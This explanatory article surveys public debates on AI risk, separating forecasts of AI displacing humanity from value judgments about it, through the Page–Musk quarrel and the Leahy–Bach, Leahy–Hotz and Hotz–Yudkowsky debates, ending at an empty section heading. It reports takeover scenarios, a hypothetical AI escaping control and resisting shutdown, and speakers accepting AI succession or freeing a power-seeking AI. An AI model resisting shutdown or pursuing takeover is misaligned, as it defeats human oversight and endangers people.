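# Public debates on AI risk in which speakers disagreed about whether replacing humans would be bad

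## What the debates are about: whether AI will displace people, and whether that would be bad

Since 2023, people have argued on podcasts, livestreams and conference stages about whether advanced artificial intelligence will kill humans or displace them. Those who see a danger usually hold that AI systems far more capable than people would pursue their own goals, and that people could not stop them. Their opponents usually answer that such systems are a long way off, or that engineers will be able to control them. In several of these debates, sometimes after an hour or more, the two speakers also turned out to disagree about whether a machine takeover would be bad. One of them did not much mind the idea, or minded only if the machines were of the wrong kind.

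"Displacement" here means that AI systems end human existence or human control of the future. The term is neutral about whether that would be good or bad. People can disagree about whether displacement will happen, which is a factual dispute, and about how good or bad it would be, which is a value dispute. Successionism is the position in the value dispute that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity.

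In *Life 3.0*, a popular book on the long-run future of AI, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) made a similar distinction years before most of these debates. He sorted expert opinion by when, if ever, machines will match people at every cognitive task, and by whether this will be good for humanity. Two of his camps see no reason to worry, but for very different reasons. The "techno-skeptics" think human-level AI is too hard to arrive for a very long time. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told Tegmark he was 100% sure it would not come in Tegmark's lifetime, and declined to lower this to 99%. The "digital utopians" mostly expect it within twenty to a hundred years and think a good result is virtually guaranteed. Both camps would argue the same side in a debate against someone who is worried, so an audience could easily take them for allies. But news of fast progress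 in AI weakens the skeptics' argument, while the utopians welcome it.

Tegmark's second question still doesn't distinguish between two views. One person may call advanced AI "good for humanity" because they expect machines to treat people well, while another may expect people to disappear and approve of that. Both could be counted as digital utopians, but only the second is a successionist.

### P(doom)

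The number debaters cite most often is P(doom), a speaker's own probability of catastrophe from AI. The term began as shorthand on internet forums around 2009 and spread widely in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. Public figures have given estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has warned of AI catastrophe for two decades).

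People who give a probability of AI doom, or "P(doom)", are not all estimating the same event. In April 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated a roughly 20% chance that AI systems take over, a roughly 20% chance that humans die on a vast scale, and a nearly 50% chance that humanity somehow irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The first two overlap only in part, because AI could take control and leave people alive, and people could use AI to kill one another without AI taking control. Christiano's P(doom) could therefore be roughly 20% or nearly 50%, depending on which event "doom" refers to.

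A worse problem is that "doom" already means something bad. Imagine two people who agree on every forecast, including a 60% chance that by 2100 humans are gone and AI systems run what remains. One thinks those systems would be good successors, and might give a P(doom) of 3% to cover the cases where something goes wrong with the successors as well. The other thinks replacement would be bad and says 60%. Their answers differ twentyfold only because they disagree about whether the same outcome would be bad. In a 2026 debate, one speaker gave a two-part answer to the P(doom) question.

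Ordinary debating habits help hide the disagreement about whether displacement would be bad. A speaker who thinks displacement is very unlikely never has to say how bad it would be. A speaker who thinks it would be fine has a good tactical reason to discuss only how likely it is, since that view is hard to defend to a live audience. Speakers who are worried about displacement tend to assume that everyone in the room wants people to go on existing. Asking speakers whether displacement would be bad if it happened reveals the disagreement, but many refuse to answer hypothetical questions.

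### The orthogonality thesis and terminal values

The idea of a terminal value, from the philosophy of AI, comes up often in these debates. A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Many people value their children's happiness this way, whereas most want money as a means to other things.

People who say they want humanity to survive may mean one of two things. Some value human survival for its own sake. Others value it because humans are, so far as anyone knows, the only beings that do science, write music or reflect on their own experience. If a machine did all of that better, the second group would lose their reason to insist on humans. Until such machines exist, the two groups can agree for years about what to do.

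The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it that name in 2012. His usual example is a superintelligent system whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such a system could understand human ethics well enough to write a better book about it than any philosopher, and would still turn the planet into paperclips, because understanding people's values doesn't require sharing them.

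The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. It does not establish how likely a bad combination is, which depends on how developers build and train AI systems. The thesis says "almost" because a very simple mind could not hold a goal it was unable to represent. Some philosophers reject the thesis. They argue that if there are moral truths, and if grasping one moves a rational mind to act on it, then a sufficiently intelligent machine would tend to become good. A defender of the thesis can accept that there are moral truths but deny that grasping them has to move anyone to act.

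Many people are relaxed about displacement because they assume that smarter successors would be better, meaning wiser and more curious, with richer projects. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the successors' intelligence doesn't guarantee any of this. The thesis is therefore a strong objection to someone who would accept good successors and expects to get them automatically. It has no force against someone who thinks intelligence is valuable whatever goal it pursues, even making paperclips.

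### Five kinds of statement

When someone in a debate sounds unbothered by the end of humanity, the remark is usually one of five things. The examples are invented.

| Kind of statement | What the speaker holds | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Displacement would be good | "Greater minds than ours taking over would be the best thing that ever happened here." |
| Conditional acceptance | Displacement would be fine if the successors had certain qualities | "If they're conscious and they're kind, they can have the place." |
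| Indifference | Displacement is not the speaker's concern, perhaps because it is far off | "In a thousand years, maybe. I've got a company to run." |
| Suspended judgement | No standpoint is privileged, so the speaker declines to call displacement bad | "Bad according to whom? I don't know of a referee." |
| Factual denial | Displacement, or a worthless future after it, will not happen | "We'll always be able to switch it off, so why ask?" |

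Commentators often hear all five positions as "he wants us dead". Only endorsers want displacement, and even they need not want anyone to suffer in the process. Someone who accepts displacement conditionally may still be alarmed about AI. They might happily hand over to conscious and kind machines, but believe that nobody knows how to build them and conclude that the laboratories should stop. Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, has popularised the phrase "worthy successor" for a non-human intelligence that meets conditions of this sort. Conditional acceptance can mean very different things depending on how strict the speaker's conditions are.

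Indifference and suspended judgement can sound alike on a recording. Indifferent speakers are describing what they think about, and may well agree, when pressed, that extinction would be terrible. A speaker who suspends judgement is making the ethical claim that there is no neutral position from which to call extinction terrible, and usually responds to pressing with more philosophical argument.

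Speakers who make a factual denial say either that machines will not take over, or that they may take over but will not produce a worthless future, for example because anything clever enough to win would be too interesting to waste the galaxy on paperclips. A listener can't tell from either claim how the speaker would feel if the forecast turned out wrong. Speakers also combine factual denial with a judgment about whether a takeover would be bad, quite often within a minute, by saying "it won't happen" and adding "and if it did, good luck to them". The second remark should be labelled separately because it is a judgment, not a forecast.

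### A worked example

Two people can disagree about the chance of displacement, *p*, or about the share of the future's value that would be lost if it happened, *v*. The distinction matters because each speaker's expected loss is *p* × *v*, by that speaker's own estimates. A *v* of 1 means everything worth having would be lost, and a *v* of 0 means nothing would be.

Anna thinks displacement is fairly likely (*p* = 30%) and would not be very bad (*v* = 0.05). Ben thinks it is very unlikely (*p* = 1.5%) but would be a total disaster (*v* = 1).

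- Anna: 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015
- Ben: 0.015 × 1 = 0.015

They expect the same loss and might well support the same policies. Anna would sound more frightened to a listener who heard only their probabilities.

Suppose Anna and Ben both see strong new evidence about *p*, such as an AI system that escapes its developers' control and resists shutdown for a month. If this evidence is twenty times more likely when displacement is coming than when it is not, Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds by twenty. Anna's *p* rises from 30% to about 90%, and her expected loss from 0.015 to about 0.045. Ben's *p* rises from 1.5% to about 23%, and his expected loss to about 0.23, more than fifteen times its starting value. Anna still thinks displacement is much more likely than Ben does, but she is much less troubled by it. No evidence about *p* can raise her expected loss above 0.05, because that is her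 loss when displacement is certain.

An argument about value has the opposite effect. If a thought experiment convinces both of them that displacement would destroy half of what matters, Anna's expected loss goes up tenfold, to 0.15, and Ben's falls by half, to 0.0075. Philosophers and debaters call a point a crux if changing your mind about it would change your conclusion. Ben's crux is *p* and Anna's is *v*. Two hours of argument about how fast AI is improving could greatly change Ben's position but would have little effect on Anna's.

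The same notation covers all five kinds of statement. An endorser counts displacement as a gain, so *v* is below zero and a higher *p* is welcome. Someone who accepts displacement conditionally sets *v* small for some successors and large for others. Someone who makes a plain factual denial sets *p* near zero and leaves *v* blank. Someone who suspends judgement refuses to give *v* a value. An indifferent speaker might give *v* an ordinary value, even 1, but give the product hardly any weight in deciding what to do.

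*v* can itself depend on another forecast. Suppose Anna's *v* is 0.05 because she thinks there is a 95% chance that the successors would be as worthwhile as people and a 5% chance that they would be worthless. If the orthogonality thesis convinced her that the two outcomes were equally likely, her *v* would rise to 0.5. But if she reached 0.05 by valuing intelligence of any kind and subtracting a little for the loss of human music and jokes, the thesis would not change her *v*. So even after a debate reveals that a speaker has a low *v*, someone still has to ask how the speaker arrived at it.

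### Larry Page and Elon Musk

The best-known early quarrel over this question took place at a private party at some point in the 2010s, and no recording of it has surfaced. Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, were friends until they argued about AI and Page called Musk a "speciesist", a word animal ethicists use for people who favour their own species.

Tegmark, who was there, gives the fullest early account of the debate between Page and Musk. He dates it to 18 July 2015, at a party that Musk and his then wife, Talulah Riley, gave in Napa Valley. Over dinner, Page and Tegmark had discussed whether machines would necessarily be conscious, which Page thought was a red herring. After cocktails, Page and Musk began a long debate that drew a growing crowd and lasted into the small hours. Page argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in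 cosmic evolution, and that the outcome is almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free rather than try to stop or enslave them. He said life would have to be digital to spread through the galaxy, which he thought it should do, and he worried that "AI paranoia" would delay all this. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. Tegmark writes that Page at times accused Musk of treating some life forms as inferior because they were made of silicon.

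Page's view had precedents. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring in *Mind Children* (1988), and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, in *The Artilect War* (2005), imagined a world war between people willing to risk humanity to build godlike machines and people determined to stop them. Tegmark also heard Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), defend digital utopianism at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Sutton's argument for succession reached a much larger audience ten years later.

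Later reporters give different accounts of the party. In *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) also put the quarrel at a Napa Valley party in July 2015. In their version, Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources, and that the best would win. Musk replied that in that case humanity was doomed. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk puts the argument at a birthday party in 2013, as Fox Business reported in *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. In Isaacson's version, Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed humans.

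Musk has told the story many times. In a 2023 interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he used to stay at Page's house and talk with him there about AI safety. Page "did not care about AI safety", he said, "or at least at the time he didn't". In April 2026 he told the story under oath, as the first witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped to found in 2015 and left in 2018. According to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026), he told the court, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist.'" The Courthouse News reporter noted in *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman* that he was most animated when he talked about Page.

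Musk also testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had answered this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives", as Reuters reported in *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). Musk's hypothetical separates the dispute over whether displacement would be bad from the dispute over whether it will happen. Neither Tegmark nor Metz and colleagues report this exchange.

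Accounts of Page's view differ. In Tegmark's account, Page endorses a digital future and predicts that it will almost certainly turn out well, but he does not say that humans will be gone. In the Times investigation, he expects a merger followed by open competition, which may or may not count as displacement. In Isaacson's version, "why would it matter" could express indifference or suspended judgement, or could just be a way of provoking a friend. Only Musk's sworn version has Page plainly accepting human extinction, as long as AI survives. None of these accounts includes a reply from Page or cites a later public statement in which he confirms or disputes the story.

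Tegmark's version deserves the most weight. He was an eyewitness, published within about two years, and gives an exact date. He was not Page's ally on this question, having co-founded the Future of Life Institute to promote AI safety research, yet he makes Page sound eloquent and principled. Metz and colleagues interviewed more than 80 people for their investigation, but only two, whom they do not name, had been at the party. If one was Tegmark, the two accounts are not independent. Page has a vocal cord condition and made his case in a whisper, outdoors, to a crowd leaning in, so even honest guests may have heard different parts of it.

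Musk was certainly there, but by 2026 he had a large stake in the story. He was seeking more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its founding purpose as a charity, and he cited Page's insult to explain why the charity had to exist. OpenAI's lead lawyer attributed the lawsuit to "sour grapes". Axios, in *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), called the Page anecdote "oft-told", and stories tend to become more pointed with retelling. Semafor reported that the jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide what was said in a conversation eleven years earlier.

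There are two explanations even for why Musk and Page's friendship ended. Metz and colleagues write that the men stopped speaking soon after the party, and that Musk called the insult "the last straw". But Musk also testified that Page refused to speak to him again after Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever, a leading Google researcher, to OpenAI. *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023), which draws on Isaacson, also ties the break to that hire. A fight over a star employee is a more ordinary reason to end a friendship than a disagreement about the far future, but both may have contributed.

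Musk's position is less simple than the word "speciesist" suggests. In October 2026, after the AI company Anthropic had barred its customers from repeated cruelty towards its models, he wrote that "cruelty to something that believes it is experiencing pain is not ok". Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans*, took this as a sign that Musk thinks machines may have feelings. Someone can think that machines deserve decent treatment and still object to their replacing people. The word "speciesist" could apply to a person's view on either question, and Page may have meant either one. A recording would let us check what Musk had asked him just before he said it.

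## Summer 2023: Connor Leahy against Joscha Bach and George Hotz

In the summer of 2023, Connor Leahy argued with Joscha Bach and George Hotz in two recorded debates on Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), a podcast that Tim Scarfe runs. Leahy had helped to start EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built open language models, and by then ran Conjecture, an AI safety company. He was also giving interviews about AI risk, such as Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). Leahy told both opponents that he cared about the outcome because he did not want himself, his family or his friends to die. He offered no theory of why humanity matters to the universe.

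### Joscha Bach and the minds that come after

On 19 June 2023, MLST published a ninety-minute debate between Leahy and Joscha Bach, a German cognitive scientist and AI researcher. They largely agreed about timing. Bach expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with abilities about as broad as a human's) within our lifetimes and "quite possibly very soon", and he called it one of the most exciting developments in the history of philosophy and science. According to MLST's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy on AI risk* (2023), he also thought global control of AI was unrealistic, while Leahy thought people could still steer it if they worked at it.

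About fourteen minutes in, Leahy stopped talking about risk. "I don't want my mom to die," he said. "I don't want to die." He said he didn't want Scarfe or Bach to die either. Two minutes later he said that he didn't care about "the unfolding of thermodynamic and efficient processes", but about his friends and family having a great time. (The wording and timing come from a list of quotations that a viewer posted under MLST's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy [HQ VERSION]* (2023).) Leahy was stating preferences rather than making forecasts, and he was refusing to discuss intelligence as a process running through the universe in which his mother would be a passing stage.

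The conversation soon returned to forecasts. At 24 minutes Bach compared civilisation to an irresponsible child, playful and with no sense of duty to its own survival. Leahy later replied that any intelligent species that can't coordinate ends in ruin by default. In his closing remarks, Leahy said that he liked the outcomes Bach liked and that living side by side with a "beautiful nice AGI" would be awesome, but that you don't get there by default. The show's summary describes both men as optimistic that beneficial AGI is possible. Anyone who read only the summary would think they disagreed only about how hard it would be to achieve.

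But "side by side" was Leahy's phrase, and Bach's hopes went further. He explained them later in 2023 in The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, a three-hour interview. The host, Michaël Trazzi, read one of Leahy's lines back to him: "If you don't do that, you die, Joscha, you die", where "that" meant working out how to build AI that shares human values. Bach answered, "I expect to die within the next 30 years or so." He said that death was already certain for both of them, and that AGI at least made it less certain.

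This reply changes the subject, because Leahy was talking about everybody dying, with nobody left. People who accept dying at eighty often do so partly because others will carry on. But Leahy had made his case in terms of particular people, who will all die anyway, so he had left himself open to the reply.

Bach said something similar about the species. "Per default, we are dead," he told Trazzi, because humans had multiplied so fast that they resembled locusts in swarming mode, and such species don't tend to last tens of millions of years. Trazzi pointed out that "by default" could mean over millions of years or within two hundred. Bach then narrowed the claim to the end of a technological civilisation with plenty of food, which need not mean extinction. When Trazzi asked how likely it was that half of humanity would die within fifty years from causes other than AI, Bach declined to give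 a number. Humanity would lose much less by being displaced if it had only a hundred years left than if it had a million. Bach's argument depends on the shorter figure, and he gave no reason to believe it.

Trazzi asked Bach for his P(doom), and Bach said it was 1 on a long enough timescale. When Trazzi asked about the next hundred years, Bach said that even if all went as well as it could, people would slowly turn into "something that we don't care about anymore". He said this was "not Doom in a sense that it's bad". Evolution would carry on until its products had aims and tastes too alien for anyone now alive to recognise. He had also written on Twitter that he did not want to die, but wanted "our mind children to live even more". Trazzi asked whether he cared about these mind children more than his actual ones, and Bach said he cared about all his children.

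For the most part, Bach accepted the replacement of humans only under strict conditions. He wanted successors that were conscious, could question themselves and could share purposes with people. He agreed with Leahy that good AI would not happen by magic. By default "we first get stupid AI", he said, and he compared current systems to golems, the clay servants of Jewish legend, which follow whatever script someone puts under their tongue. He wanted safety protocols like those in biotechnology, and research on small conscious systems, perhaps about as clever as a cat. Asked if he would kill himself so that one conscious AI could live, he said it depended on the AI.

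His remark about the best possible case comes closer to endorsing replacement, because the good outcome it describes includes nobody recognisably human. But he was describing gradual change that does not require killing anyone. He was not indifferent, and he did not suspend judgement, because he thinks some values are better than others and has a test for telling which.

Bach judged agents by how long a game they can play. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach*, he gave the example of cancer, which plays a shorter game than the organism it lives in. He told Trazzi that two players who expect to meet forever have every reason to cooperate, whereas two who meet once are tempted to cheat. He therefore wanted to align AI with whichever agent plays the longest game, and he connected this agent with Thomas Aquinas's idea of God as the best possible agent.

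The difficulty for Bach is that a machine that filled the galaxy with paperclips and guarded them for ten billion years would also be playing a very long game. His partial answer was that growing complexity tends to reduce friction, and that suffering and violence are kinds of friction. This is a forecast about what advanced minds will be like, so the orthogonality thesis is directly relevant to it. A system can also reduce friction by getting rid of whatever resists it. Bach's calm about the far future therefore depends partly on a prediction, which evidence about the goals AI systems actually acquire should be able to undermine.

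### George Hotz, Somalia and the tiger

George Hotz became famous for unlocking the iPhone and then for breaking the security of the PlayStation 3. By 2023 he had founded comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance devices, and tiny corp, which builds computers for AI. Later that summer, before his 15 August debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, he debated Leahy on the same podcast. He opened by agreeing with Leahy's best-known line, that "we're super, super fucked".

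Hotz began by comparing how humans and computers had changed. A human from 1980 and a human from 2020 are much alike, but a 1980 computer is an Apple II and a 2020 one is a fast MacBook. He expected computers to overtake humans and saw no reason for their progress to stop, barring a major catastrophe. He concluded that people can't choose whether there will be far more intelligence in the world, only who has it. He said he was afraid of one person or a small group having a superintelligence when he did not, but not of living among superintelligences.

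Hotz illustrated this with "chicken man", the owner of a chicken farm. Chicken man rules his chickens because he is cleverer, not because he is bigger, since cow man rules animals much larger than himself. Hotz argued that if governments restrict open-source AI and let only trusted people buy computing power, everyone else will be in the chickens' position. His remedy was to give everybody an AI, so that no one gets far enough ahead to rule.

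Leahy agreed with Hotz about tyrants, and said that a controllable superintelligence in the hands of a sadist would be worse than a machine that killed everyone to make paperclips. But he thought humanity would never reach that stage, because nobody gets a superintelligence that helps them unless someone solves hard technical problems first. Multiple superintelligences would fight or bargain with one another, he said, and "humans just get cut out entirely". He also used the farm example against Hotz. Chicken man keeps chickens for their meat, and will have no need of them once he finds a better source. Leahy thought a group of clever people could solve the technical problems in perhaps ten years, if they had the time.

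Leahy's second point was that cooperation is a technology that people can improve. He said two adult male chimpanzees from rival bands can hardly meet without violence, whereas he had just watched a video of a screaming row in a parliament where nobody threw a punch. Hotz did not believe that enlightened cooperation explained this. He said people behave because they have been frightened by an overwhelming power such as the FBI, against which one man has no chance, while a chimp has some chance against another chimp. He wanted "individual sovereignty", a world where each person could produce food, water, health care and electricity off the grid, and where it would take a crowd to bring one person down.

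The disagreement about values became explicit about nineteen minutes in. Leahy asked whether the median American or the median Somali is less afraid, and Hotz said the American. Leahy found this strange, because Somalia had much less government to be afraid of. Hotz replied, "In Somalia, you have a chance. In America, you do not." He said he would rather worry about a neighbour with a rocket launcher than live under an absolute tyranny. Leahy asked why, then, he wasn't living in Somalia.

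Hotz gave two answers. The first was that he was weak. He said a tiger would rather lie in a zoo eating chopped fish than chase an antelope, and that it takes a very strong tiger to refuse. Leahy, who prefers the country he thinks is better and lives accordingly, found this confusing. Hotz meant that people can want what diminishes them. His extreme example was wireheading, stimulating the brain's reward system directly so that a person feels content whatever is happening. Each step towards that might be pleasant. His second answer was that he had a better chance in America of building an AGI, which he would use to make a spaceship, leave at close to the speed of light and block all communication behind him.

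Leahy's question was a good one, since what people do is evidence of what they want, but it doesn't refute Hotz. A man can sincerely admire the hard life and still stay in San Diego, just as a smoker can sincerely say that smoking is bad for him. Leahy made a better reply when he asked whether it would be all right if some of the tigers decided to build the zoo themselves. Hotz said it would, but that zoos don't come about that way. Leahy called the tiger's wildness an aesthetic preference, and thought that people should be free to spend their resources on whichever such preferences they have. Hotz answered that the system will never sell you anything that conflicts with it.

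For most of the debate Hotz was not arguing about human survival, but he said explicitly that he would prefer death to some ways of surviving. About seventy minutes in, he said that "mass wire heading is a fate worse than big war and everyone dies". Leahy then asked him to imagine a weapon that anyone could build in a kitchen and that would destroy the universe. Hotz thought everyone in that world would die whatever they did, while Leahy thought people might coordinate well enough to prevent it. Hotz said this would take "some unbelievable degree of tyranny and I'd rather die".

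The first of those remarks is about everybody, and the second is only about himself. A single AI that kept all of humanity blissful on electrodes would displace humans without killing anyone, because it would end their control of the future. Hotz hated that prospect more than extinction. He never said that it would be good for machines to replace people. When Leahy brought up a small minority of accelerationists who, he said, literally wanted AI to replace all humans, Hotz did not defend them, but he thought the government was more likely to kill everyone. He would accept very large risks to people's lives to keep them free.

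Hotz also had a factual reason for fearing extinction less than Leahy did. He thought that thousands of AIs "pulling society in every which direction" would never all agree to kill people. He accepted that two people alone with a vastly superior algorithm would "have a real problem", but did not believe that such a leap was available. Leahy replied that the AIs wouldn't need to agree, because each would do "some random bullshit" and none of it would include humans. Despite these disagreements, Hotz said he would support a rule against any organisation holding a large share of the world's computing power, perhaps more than 20%, and Leahy thought this sensible. Leahy also wanted a limit on the absolute size of training runs, because he suspected that existing hardware was already enough to do terrible damage with the right software.

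Near the end, Leahy asked why a power-seeking AI would not manipulate its owner. Hotz said he would treat it as a friend, lobby for its rights and let it go free. Leahy objected that the AI would have to keep him alive. Hotz said he could fend for himself, and that once he no longer could, he was "ready to die". Leahy said that he was not, but he told Hotz that his position was consistent, that he respected it, and that he wasn't sure he could talk him out of it.

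### How much ordinary attachments can prove

Leahy gave Hotz a fuller version of what he had told Bach. He said he liked his family and he liked humans, and that in twenty or fifty years he wanted to be in a world where he and his friends were not dead. He was "not gonna justify this on some global beauty". This argument is attractive because it needs no moral theory. If someone asks "bad according to whom?", the answer is Leahy and nearly everyone else. Listeners who share his attachments already have a reason to want AI companies to be careful, whatever the purpose of the universe may be. Under the MLST video of the Bach debate, one viewer called Leahy "annoying and standoffish", while another praised Bach for his respect for life.

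Within a minute, Hotz proposed a counterexample, a world where everyone has electrodes in the brain and feels wonderful, Leahy's friends are alive, nobody is suffering and there is no war. Leahy said that he had other criteria too, which he called "vague aesthetic preferences over reality". This is reasonable, because hardly anyone can write down everything they care about. But it means that "I don't want my friends to die" rules out one kind of bad future and doesn't help much in judging the rest. The two men tested this on a story in which a single AI gives people whatever they want, short of harming others. Leahy thought it was probably a good world, if anyone who wanted to could go back to the wilderness. Hotz thought that almost nobody would manage to go back. Both expected a lot of people to end up wireheaded.

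A second gap is that the people Leahy named are alive now. Suppose a mother of seventy has fifteen years left and, to invent some numbers, rushing to build AGI brings a 40% chance that everyone dies at once and a 60% chance of medicine that gives her another hundred years. Her expected remaining life is then sixty years with the rush and fifteen without it, so a son who cared only about keeping her alive would choose to rush. Bach's remark that death is already certain suggests this argument. Leahy has a good reply, because he was asking Hotz for a pause of a couple of years, not a permanent ban. If a five-year pause cut the risk from 40% to 10%, and she lived through it, she could expect about ninety-five years. Attachments to living people can therefore support a delay, but its length depends on the forecasts.

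Leahy's appeals to the people he knows are an even weaker argument against a slow succession. Suppose that over three centuries people have fewer and fewer children, machines take over more and more of what they did, and the last humans die comfortably in old age. Leahy might well hate this future, but nobody's mother is killed in it, so to say why he would have to appeal to something beyond the people he knows, such as wanting there to be humans at all. Bach's best possible case is much like this one.

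Bach objected to Leahy's reliance on preferences. As Bach understood the argument, Leahy prefers not to die or suffer, others have their own preferences, and the rest is conflict and negotiation. "You cannot just say, I steal because I like chocolate," Bach told Trazzi. He also argued that people can change what they want. A child doesn't want to go to the dentist, but a parent learns to want it on the child's behalf. And because Genghis Khan's preferences were human too, a preference doesn't deserve respect just for being human. Bach thought people should work out what to want from the conditions they live in and from how their choices will affect the future.

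Bach is right that wanting something doesn't show that one ought to have it. But his appeal to the longest game has the same weakness. The fact that some agents outlast others doesn't show that anyone should want to last, or should prefer a universe with more agency in it, unless they already care about those things. Bach didn't live by his theory either. Trazzi offered him ten dollars for his dog, on the terms that the dog would die and the whole family would forget it had ever existed. Bach refused, but didn't justify his refusal in terms of the long game. He has been a vegetarian since he was fourteen, and he admitted that he had no rational argument for why others should put the suffering of animals above their own nutrition.

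A person who does not share Leahy's attachments can say so, as Hotz did about his own death, and Leahy then has no way of showing that they are mistaken. He can reply that displacement is not a choice anyone makes only for themselves. He told Hotz that he would like to live in a world where Hotz could take his spaceship and go, and he thought the right to leave was the most important thing a country could offer. Someone may be content to make way for machines themselves, but Leahy's mother has not agreed to it. To accept this argument, the other person need only agree that people shouldn't decide such things for one another, which is much less than loving humanity, and Hotz in particular could hardly refuse it. The argument is much weaker against Bach's gradual version, in which each generation might consent to the next small change.

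## 15 August 2023: George Hotz against Eliezer Yudkowsky

Hotz debated Eliezer Yudkowsky later the same summer, live on Twitter and YouTube. For most of the ninety minutes they argued about whether AI could kill everyone, and only a few short exchanges showed how much Hotz would mind if it did. The moderator, the podcast interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, began by promising to "mostly stay out of the way", according to the transcript excerpt in Glasp's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023). He mostly did, but he twice asked Hotz what would happen to people if Hotz's own forecast came true.

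Hotz chose the topics, and Yudkowsky defended views he had held for years. Hotz seemed to think that if he could refute any one step in Yudkowsky's scenario, that would show people were safe. Yudkowsky kept answering that his conclusion did not depend on that step.

### How fast, and how big a gap

Hotz began by agreeing that an AI could improve its own design. He also accepted the orthogonality thesis, so he could not assume that intelligent machines would be kind. But he denied that an AI could go through runaway self-improvement on a server farm and then kill everyone with tiny diamond robots. He thought this was an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence. People who worry about AI use the word "foom" for the runaway scenario, in which a system improves itself, the improved system makes the next improvement faster, and within days or weeks it has far surpassed humans.

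Yudkowsky replied that his argument didn't depend on foom, because a large enough gap between machines and people would be fatal however long it took to open. Hotz wondered whether such a gap was possible, since people working together are already far cleverer than any one of them, and he called corporations and governments superintelligences. He gave the example of the 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. Hotz thought the crowd would have won easily with more practice. Yudkowsky said that no group of humans, however practised, could beat the chess program Stockfish 15. He compared people to planets, helpful AIs to moons, and other AIs to suns, which no number of planets and moons could outweigh.

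Hotz had already accepted that a large enough gap in intelligence would be deadly. "If aliens were to show up here, we're dead, right?" he asked about fifteen minutes in. Yudkowsky was slightly more hopeful, giving unknown aliens about a 5% chance of being nice. Hotz then said that against minds billions of times smarter than humanity, "yeah, we're in trouble". So he was disputing whether and how soon such minds would appear.

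Hotz thought timing mattered because it tells people when to shut AI down, and because more time would let them solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He added that politicians would want to know whether they had one year, ten or a thousand. Yudkowsky said nobody could predict the date, and he laughed at the idea that more time would bring a solution, because he had met the people working on it. Hotz was confident that there would be no superintelligence within ten years. When asked how he knew, he cited his 2015 prediction that there would be no self-driving cars within ten years. This was a poor example, because driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix.

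A better argument for Hotz's view of timing is that slow progress leaves time for warnings, whereas foom might leave none. Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, thought that Hotz had lost, but hoped that early AI disasters would be loud and visible. He imagined someone telling an AI agent to kill a political activist, and the agent hiring a swarm of drones on a criminal marketplace to do it. After a few such attacks, governments would pass drastic laws within days. Yudkowsky's remedy, international control of AI chips, would need this sort of alarm to become politically possible. Both debaters said that such control sounded terrifying, but Yudkowsky wanted it anyway.

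Hotz and Yudkowsky kept repeating the same points about diamond robots. Hotz said that designing them was a search problem too hard to solve in one go, and Yudkowsky kept asking how he knew. Hotz pointed out that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had learned from measured proteins rather than working from the laws of physics. Yudkowsky answered that it had needed no new experiments, only existing measurements. On his blog the next day, Hotz, who writes as geohot, compared designing the robots to guessing an AES key, the secret number behind a standard form of encryption, which he did not expect even a superintelligence to do. But the designers of AES tried to remove every pattern that could shorten the search, whereas AlphaFold works because proteins are full of such patterns. Yudkowsky also said that an AI would not need the robots to kill everyone.

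They also argued about how far machines could surpass the human brain. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Hotz thought the brain was close to this limit, while Yudkowsky thought it was about a million times less efficient than the limit allows. Hotz's own estimate of the brain's computing power weakens his claim. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*, from June 2023, he put one person's computing power at 20 petaflops, or 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough for roughly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. That allows more than 300,000 erasures per operation, so the brain is near the limit only if each operation needs about that many. A machine in a data centre can also use more than 20 watts.

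Hotz also forecast on his blog when machines would match humanity's computing power. He estimated that all the world's machines had 2 zettaflops and all its people 160,000, so machines had 16 doublings to go. At four years each, this would take about 65 years. He got the four years by dividing the stock of 2 zettaflops by yearly production of 0.5. But he also assumed that production would grow in proportion to the stock, and a stock that grows by 25% a year doubles in about three years, which shortens the forecast to roughly 50 years. In the debate, Yudkowsky accepted that humanity had far more computing power in total, but thought the total was misleading because people combine their brains so badly.

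### Could superintelligences cooperate?

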